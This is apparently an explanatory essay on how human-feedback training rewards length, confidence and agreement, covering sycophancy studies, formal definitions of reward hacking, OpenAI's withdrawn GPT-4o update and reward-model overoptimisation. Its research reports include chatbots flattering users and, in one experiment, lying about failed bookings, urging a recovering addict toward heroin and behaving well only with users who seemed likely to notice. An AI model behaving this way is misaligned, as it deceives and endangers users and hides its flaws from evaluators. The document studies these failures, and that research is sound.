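In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions and edited the results by hand. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had mistakes in spelling or grammar. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Some of the factual errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

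Crowdworkers in the United States compared the answers in pairs. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points implies winning 64% of the time. The table converts these ratings into expected wins, counting a tie as half a win.

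| First answer | Second answer | Crowdworkers choose the first | Experts choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | Correct, short | 67% | 68% |
| Correct, long | Poor grammar, long | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, long | Several major factual errors, long | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, short | Several major factual errors, long | 42% | 69% |

When both answers were correct, crowdworkers and experts preferred the longer one by almost the same margin. That preference is reasonable, since a longer correct answer usually contains more information. But crowdworkers also leaned towards a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one, while experts clearly favoured the correct one.

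The experts apparently liked length as much as the crowdworkers did but were better at spotting errors. People therefore seem to prefer longer false answers mainly when they miss the errors, not because they value length above truth. The experts judged few pairs, so their figures are rough. They also penalized smaller errors less, rating a long answer with about three minor factual errors the same as a short correct one.

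When Wu and Aji asked people to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963). Hosking and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. People who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely. Asking about accuracy can at least make raters give more weight to the errors they do find.

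Public leaderboards provide evidence from people who ask their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength in the way that a reward model gives each answer a score. The research group that ran the site, LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), added terms for style:

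P(A beats B) = σ(strength(A) − strength(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. The strengths then estimate how the chatbots would rank if their answers were alike in all those features.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists (0.031). Headings and bold type had even lower coefficients. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. Controlling for all four features lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

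In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the analysis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Length still had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.238, and emoji made almost no difference. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them and preferred the answers that did. In the adjusted ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

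Another leaderboard produced similar results later that year. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Almost nine in ten users had a college degree, so the preference for length is not limited to people with little education.

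None of these leaderboard analyses checks whether the answers were true, so they show that voters favour long answers but not whether voters favour them over accurate ones. Longer answers may also be better. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning. A ranking that controls for length could therefore penalise a chatbot for useful detail.

Arena has kept finding influences on votes that are unrelated to the quality of an answer. In 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ongoing chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May describes corrections for two biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose chatbot they had been talking to. In June, Arena launched a ranking of chatbots that carry out tasks, based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. This behaviour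 may be a better guide than votes, although people also download reports whose errors they haven't noticed.

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove the bias towards length. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 showed a stronger bias towards length than either group of people. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), correcting for an AI judge's preference for length raised the correlation between its ranking of chatbots and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

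### Agreement with the user

Chatbots often give way to users who are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged chatbots' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

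To find out whether raters encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared, taken from a dataset published by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more authoritative, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer, with the other features held equal.

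Using only GPT-4's labels of the answers' features, a model predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in comparisons it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers, but GPT-4 judged which answers were more truthful, so the estimate would not reflect errors that both GPT-4 and the raters missed.

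Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In Anthropic's collection, raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user 35.5% of the time and the one that agreed less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In the remaining cases, the two answers agreed with the user equally. The gap was 8.6 points among Chatbot Arena votes and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries.

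Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in Anthropic's collection and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap shrank to 3.4 points in Anthropic's collection and became slightly negative in Community Alignment, but it grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena.

One possible reason is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. People may be more forgiving of flattery when it is directed at them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

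Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a persuasive falsehood could rate higher than a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to a user who states one of them. One reply only corrected the user, another also explained why the user was wrong, and a sycophantic reply agreed. To make the sycophantic replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

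The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction contradict the user, so agreement with the user can't explain why the explained correction did so much better than the bare one. The scores seem to have depended largely on whether a reply included an explanation, sound or not.

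Crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections, without internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. Flattery probably does not explain their mistakes, because the sycophantic replies agreed with an imaginary user, not with the crowdworkers. Some may have shared the misconception, and others probably believed an argument they could not check.

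The Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistakes or adopt a user's wrong answer. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on arguments that users said they liked or disliked. It showed some sycophancy before that stage, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contribute too.

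### Why confidence stops being a useful cue

It makes sense to trust a confident person, because how sure people sound usually depends on how much they know. DeVilling argues in *The Polite Liar* (2025) that when people assert something, they present themselves as being in a position to know it. People who keep asserting falsehoods lose credibility. A person's long, detailed answer is also a useful cue, because it takes effort and is hard to write without knowing the subject. Agreement is informative when someone has reached the same view independently.

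A chatbot can write a confident sentence as easily as a hesitant one, and it can write a long answer without doing any research. If the user has already stated an opinion, the chatbot's agreement with it is not independent. Training can therefore make a chatbot sound more knowledgeable without teaching it anything.

Suppose a chatbot answers half of all questions confidently and is right on 90% of them. It hedges on the other half and is right on 30%. A reader who relies only on the confident answers is wrong one time in ten. Then suppose training removes every hedge and changes nothing else. The chatbot is still right on 60% of all questions, but its answers all sound equally confident, so a reader who relies on confident answers is now wrong four times in ten.

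Even careful raters can teach a chatbot to sound too confident. When the chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question, it may produce one guess with a hedge and another without, each equally likely to be right. A rater who can't check them, and who has found that confident people tend to know more, chooses the guess without the hedge. The reward model then learns to give unhedged guesses higher scores. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a single instruction to sound knowledgeable likewise made the chatbot's tone an unreliable sign of what it knew, but crowdworkers still trusted the tone.

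Cues can mislead a reward model even when raters apply them correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when most users in the comparisons are right, raters will have good reason to prefer responses that agree with them, but a model may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general. The model may then agree with users who are wrong.

On Scale AI's leaderboard, users favoured answers that took longer to load, possibly because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. If developers rewarded a chatbot based on those votes, it could score better just by pausing.

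Raters reward truth when they can recognise it. Those in Anthropic's collection rewarded answers that GPT-4 judged more truthful, and Wu and Aji's experts strongly preferred correct answers to ones with major errors. These results don't support DeVilling's claim that truth goes entirely unrewarded in this kind of training. When raters can't recognise the truth, they reward confidence, length and a convincing explanation, all of which a chatbot can learn to supply whether or not it is right.

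Users may not notice that a cue has become unreliable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more than other models and rated the sycophantic ones as less biased.

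## What reward hacking is and is not

A chatbot that learns to sound certain because raters like certainty may be hacking its reward, since it scores higher without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Researchers call the score that training raises the *proxy reward*, and the standard it is meant to represent the *gold reward*. In RLHF, the proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the gold reward is whatever the developers wanted from an answer, including truth.

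OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress in the race. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20% higher on average than human players without finishing the course.

Anyone can see that the boat has not finished the race. With a chatbot, people may disagree about what the gold reward is, and a worse answer can look like a better one, so the exact definition of reward hacking matters more.

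### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies by the average reward that each one earns, written J. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_gold(π) > J_gold(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. If no such pair exists among the available policies, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the gold reward.

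In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms, so the proxy is hackable.

The robot has only eight sets of rooms to choose from, but a language model has infinitely many policies because it can make any answer slightly more or less likely. Skalse and colleagues proved that in the language model's situation, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the gold reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

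An invented example shows why the condition is so demanding. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 to a user, "I don't know" is worth 4, and a false answer is worth 0. The reward model scores them 10, 2 and 0, which is the right order. A chatbot that always guesses, and is right 30% of the time, averages 3 on both the gold scale and the proxy. A chatbot that always says "I don't know" averages 4 on the gold scale but only 2 on the proxy. Training on the proxy would favour the guesser, even though the reward model scores "I don't know" above a false answer.

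Saying "I don't know" earns the same gold reward as guessing with 40% accuracy, but the same proxy reward as guessing with 20% accuracy. A guesser whose accuracy is between those two figures therefore scores higher than "I don't know" on the proxy and lower on the gold reward. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea in their simplest proof. If the two rewards place some policy at different points between the worst policy and the best, a mixture of the worst and best that falls between those points will score higher than that policy on one reward and lower on the other.

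The proxy in the example would be unhackable if the chatbot's only options were to be always right, always wrong or always silent. Skalse and colleagues showed that any finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the gold reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needed, which is that the policies must not all lie on one line, as they would if each were a different mixture of the same two answers.

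Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not make it unhackable, because those policies can still vary their probabilities continuously. The same should be true of policies that a KL penalty keeps close to the reference policy, so the penalty can limit the damage but can't make the proxy unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward models are "almost certainly hackable", but add that this is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. Their definition includes disagreements between the learned and true rewards that would never arise in training, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change and gets no reward for it. The theorem implies that almost no reward model can be guaranteed safe, but it is not an estimate of how often training goes wrong or how badly.

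### Falling below the starting point

A test that nearly every proxy fails can't separate good proxies from bad ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore define hacking by its results. They require the proxy to correlate with the gold reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. This makes it a reasonable choice at the outset. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy then leaves the policy worse than it was before:

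J_gold(optimised policy) < J_gold(reference policy)

Under this definition, a chatbot that ends up mediocre has not hacked its reward if it is no worse than when it started. In the invented example, a chatbot that nearly always admitted ignorance hacks its reward when it learns to guess, because it falls from about 4 to 3. A chatbot that guessed from the start and stays at 3 has not hacked its reward, even though the two now behave identically.

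The definition also depends only on total gold reward. If training makes a chatbot much more helpful and somewhat more inclined to invent facts, its gold reward may rise overall, in which case Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result hacking. Critics who say that RLHF teaches chatbots to make things up are usually concerned with that particular fault, and their argument requires only that the reward made it more common.

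### Error, overfitting, Goodhart's law and deception

A chatbot trained with RLHF can give a false answer without reward hacking. If it gives the wrong date for a battle because its pretraining text had the wrong date, and the right date would have scored at least as well, the reward did not cause the mistake. To show that a false answer is a hack, researchers need evidence that such mistakes, or the kind of answer that contains them, earned reward and became more common as a result.

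Accidentally rewarding the wrong thing isn't reward hacking either. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories cheerfully, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude reversed rewards from their definition because such a reward was never a reasonable proxy.

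Reward hacking differs from overfitting, which means matching the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. A policy that hacks its reward can score just as highly on new prompts, because the flawed reward applies to those prompts too. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on each comparison only once to keep it from overfitting, and their summariser still learned a shortcut. But a reward model that does overfit its comparisons may give unfamiliar answers arbitrarily high scores, which a policy can then exploit.

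Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law applies to people and institutions as well as machines. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that turn away their best applicants to look more selective. It also covers mild cases, in which a score becomes less informative but the results still improve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for cases in which optimisation favours outputs that score well but are worse by the true objective. According to the same survey, reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation.

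Deliberate deception requires more than reward hacking does. People who deceive think that what they say is false and want someone else to believe it. The boat program needed no beliefs about anyone, since training strengthened whatever actions had scored well. A chatbot can pick up a confident tone in the same way, without a plan to mislead.

### Exploiting the scorer or the rater

A policy can exploit the gap between the reward model and the raters' judgments, or the gap between those judgments and the truth. Ziegler and colleagues' project produced an example of each. In a trial without human raters, the reward came from a program trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. When the team removed the KL penalty, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" No reader would choose that as a happy continuation of a story, so the policy had exploited a flaw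 in the program. OpenAI's 2020 summariser similarly exploited a reward model trained on human comparisons when the researchers optimised the summariser too hard against it.

The 2019 summariser, by contrast, gave raters what they preferred. After training on 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

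A rule that took the first three sentences did even better, beating the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, and the trained model 55% and 60% of the time. The opening of a Reddit post is unlikely to be a better summary than a human-written one nearly every time. Much of this result is probably because some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing against copying.

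They also checked 30 summaries of each kind from each of four models, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

| Training | Accurate on Reddit posts | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitating human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only (the copier) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

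The copier was by far the most accurate, because a sentence taken whole from an article is usually still true. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or ran separate events together. Human feedback improved accuracy only a little in a model that had first learned to imitate human summaries and that copied much less. This suggests that the copier was accurate because it copied, not because it had become generally better at telling true statements from false ones.

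Whether the copier hacked its reward depends on what the gold reward was. If the gold reward was accuracy alone, the copier succeeded. But Ziegler and colleagues wanted good summaries, and they describe a mismatch between that aim and what the raters evaluated. By Laidlaw and colleagues' test, the copier probably did not hack its reward, because it was much more accurate than the pretrained model it started from. Its summaries also shared more wording with human-written ones than the pretrained model's did.

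By the ordinary definition, the copier still looks like a hack, because much of its reward came from being easy to check rather than from summarising well. It suggests that exploiting raters need not lead to falsehood, since these raters used a shortcut that favoured true statements. Raters who take a confident tone or a long answer as a sign of knowledge can end up favouring false statements.

### The GPT-4o update

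In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

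OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users enjoy flattery, they will press thumbs-up during training and prefer the flattering model in the trial.

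OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its tests for those problems mostly to track progress.

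This looks like a hack of the raters, who here were the users. They apparently liked the answers, but their approval did not show that the answers were good for them. However, OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company published no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs-up signal. The primary signal that had restrained sycophancy was also a reward, though OpenAI doesn't say what it consisted of. The case is therefore evidence against a particular mixture of rewards more than against reward training in general.

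### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which user approval was the target. The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones.

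Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways of pleasing these users. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose would help him through a critic's visit. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of essential medication. The simulated patient who skipped the dose had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot was rewarded for changing what the user did.

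The booking tests come closest to hallucination. The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that it had made the booking. When asked about a film festival, it made up a weekend pass with dates and a price of $50, although the error message included an instruction not to provide incorrect information. Reward led the chatbot to invent facts even though it had the information it needed to be honest.

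When only 2% of users would reward harmful replies, and a note about each user's character showed which ones they were, the chatbot learned to behave badly with those users and well with the rest. Its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse after this training than before.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking tests, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

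Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied, to see whether it was deceiving users on purpose. Some of that reasoning was consistent with a strategy of manipulation. More often, the chatbot justified whatever behavior the reward had encouraged, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". The false bookings misled users, but the experiment does not establish that the chatbot intended this.

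The users were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward bad behaviour in ways they thought some real people might. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, because a chatbot normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, but it can still learn what earns high ratings from raters in general.

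### When optimisation increases sycophancy

Optimising a reward can make a chatbot more sycophantic or less so. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which to expect, using the formula for the ideal policy that multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β). Suppose that a user states something false and that a share p of the reference policy's replies agree. Training then changes that share by

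p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that agree with the user, m_correct is the same average over the replies that correct the user, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement becomes more common whenever m_agree is larger than m_correct.

If optimisation is weak, this amounts to asking which kind of reply has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation favours the few highest-scoring replies much more. In an invented example, half of the replies agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, but one in ten is very persuasive and scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, so weak optimisation, with β at 10, slightly lowers the share of replies that agree, to 48%. Stronger optimisation raises that share, to 52% with β at 1 and 85% with β at 0.5. A developer who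 tried only light training would conclude that this reward discouraged sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies to the raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters' choices correctly, agreeing replies get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds that a rater prefers agreement to correction are positive. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, and correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds are then about −0.28, so the reward model favours corrections on average.

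They also suggest that the bias will be greater when people rate answers to their own questions, since people may prefer answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs. They did not test this, but it would fit the GPT-4o case, in which the thumbs-up signal came from the people who wrote the messages.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then used best-of-n on ordinary chatbot replies. Raising n made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less likely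 on the others.

The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most of the prompts, and optimisation helped there. On the rest, the experiment can't show whether the bias came from the raters or from errors in learning their preferences. Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes a reward model that has learned raters' preferences from unlimited data, so any bias in it must come from the raters. The reward models they tested had learned from limited data and may have favoured agreement on some prompts where the raters would have preferred the correction.

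## Why a reward model can be less reliable than its raters

When a reward model gives a sycophantic answer a high score, either raters like such answers or the model has predicted their choices badly. Bad predictions are the subject of the Stanford lecture's fifth claim, that models of human preferences are even more unreliable than the preferences themselves. Yang illustrates it with a graph from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarisation project, which shows a reward model's scores rising while people liked the summaries less and less. The project also produced some of the best evidence that a reward model can be as reliable as a rater.

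### The summarisation project

Reddit users often add a short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), to a long post. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and trained models to imitate the summaries. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Raters made 64,832 comparisons between summaries during the project. For the main results, the team trained reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and used each to train a policy of the same size.

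Raters preferred the larger policy's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 70% of the time, or about 65% after an adjustment for length. They preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the users' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries. Raters gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger policy's summaries and 23% of the users'. A reward model that predicted raters' choices badly is unlikely to have produced these gains.

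### About as reliable as one rater

Stiennon and colleagues also measured directly how often the reward models chose the same summary as a rater. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a reward model couldn't match the rater just by telling a strong summariser from a weak one. In the table, a panel's choice is the majority vote of several other raters.

| Source of the summaries | Another rater agreed | 1.3B reward model agreed | 6.7B reward model agreed | Panel agreed |
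|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, smaller imitation model | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Reddit, larger imitation model | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| Reddit, larger RLHF policy | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| News, larger imitation model | 66.9% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 74.5% |

On the smaller imitation model's summaries, the larger reward model matched raters slightly more often than they matched each other, though the difference is within the margin of error. It also matched the researchers 78.0% of the time, while individual raters matched them 77.7% of the time. The news articles were a harder test because the reward models were trained only on Reddit posts, but the larger one did about as well as a rater.

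A reward model can predict a person's choice better than another person can, because it learns from many raters at once. Suppose 80% of raters would choose summary A over summary B. Two raters picked at random will make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A reward model that has learned the majority's preference always scores A higher, so it matches a random rater 80% of the time. The model is no better at judging quality than the raters are, but it doesn't reproduce their individual lapses.

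Most pairs in the training data had only one judgement, so the reward model could not rely on a majority vote for each pair. It had to learn what the preferred summaries had in common across thousands of pairs. One rater's mistake on one pair therefore has little effect, because other raters who judged similar pairs did not make the same mistake, but mistakes that most raters share do not cancel out.

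Averaging raters' judgments can help only if the raters tend to favor one option. On pairs that split them evenly, even a perfect reward model would match a random rater only half the time. The larger reward model still had some room for improvement, since the panels matched individual raters more often than it did on all the Reddit summaries. The panels also matched the researchers 84.4% of the time on the smaller imitation model's summaries. The larger reward model was therefore a fair substitute for one rater but not for several.

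Raters and reward models both did worse on pairs from the RLHF policy, where the summaries were presumably closer in quality. ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, did no better than chance on those pairs. The reward models were an improvement over earlier automatic scores.

### Shortcuts the reward models learned

A reward model can have particular weaknesses that its overall agreement rate doesn't show. To look for them, Stiennon and colleagues made pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be clearly better. The table shows how often each reward model scored that summary higher.

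| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | The same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| User's own summary | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| User's own summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

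Both models nearly always gave a lower score to a summary that confused who did what to whom. But the larger model's preference was close to chance when the only difference between two summaries was that the title appeared twice in one of them. The smaller model usually gave a higher score to a summary that ended with "What should I do?", even though these posts came from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Many of the other posts in the project did ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to associate a closing question with a good summary.

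The larger reward model agreed with raters more often overall than the smaller one, but it was less accurate on the probes with repeated titles and random sentences. Both failures would make sense if it scored longer text too highly.

Another test supports that explanation. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then asked different raters to compare the versions. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred the improved version 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 76.2% for people and 66.0% for the reward model. Some of the shorter edits may have been weaker improvements, which could explain why people preferred them less often, but the reward model's rate fell by more than theirs.

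In one example from the paper, a post described how a friend had smashed the writer's phone, and the summary ended by saying that the writer had lost "a good friend". A rater changed "friend" to "phone", and the reward model's score fell by 0.64. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model was predicting that about 65% of raters would prefer the uncorrected version. Most of the paper's example edits raised the score, as they should have.

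### Optimising too hard

The graph in the Stanford lecture comes from a separate experiment with an earlier reward model of 1.3 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against it with KL penalties of different sizes. A smaller penalty let the policy optimize more strongly for the reward model's score. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written.

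Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted that raters would like the summaries even more, but raters liked them less. Eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences, so policies with higher scores tended to produce summaries that people liked less.

The paper includes summaries from a policy 250 nats from the reference policy. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary described a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". A complaint about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Most of the summaries followed a template that scored well with the reward model: a phrase beginning "negatively effecting", then an insult about somebody's behaviour,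 then a plea such as "pls halp".

Raters had unintentionally encouraged this style by preferring summaries that mentioned the problem, its causes and the request for help. The template has a slot for each of these. The reward model apparently gave credit for filling the slots and penalized the misspellings, abuse and monotony too lightly. These flaws were probably rare in the summaries that raters had compared.

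### Why the policy finds the reward model's errors

Researchers measure agreement rates on summaries they have chosen, most of which are ordinary, whereas training a policy searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one summary in a thousand gets an extremely high score by mistake. A test on 100 random summaries has about a 90% chance of including none of these, so the reward model will look reliable. Best-of-n with 1,000 summaries has a 63% chance of drawing at least one, and if it does, it will select one of them.

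Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n because it changes what the policy writes. If an odd phrase scores well, the policy becomes more likely to use it again and to try variations on it. Over many rounds, it can learn to write text that the reference policy would almost never produce. At a KL divergence of 250 nats, a typical summary was about 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely to come from the trained policy as from the reference policy. The summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so that is a factor of at least 180 per token on average.

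*Distribution shift* is the difference between the text a model learned from and the text it later has to judge. The shift in this experiment was extreme. Only about 2,600 of the reward model's roughly 47,000 training comparisons involved a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats from the reference policy. Nothing in the comparisons showed how raters would react to text like the garbled summaries, so the scores depended on how the reward model happened to extend the patterns it had learned.

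More comparisons of the same kind would improve a reward model only slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend for data continued, a gain of five points would take about 23 times as many comparisons. These gains were measured on ordinary summaries, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the model would be on strange ones.

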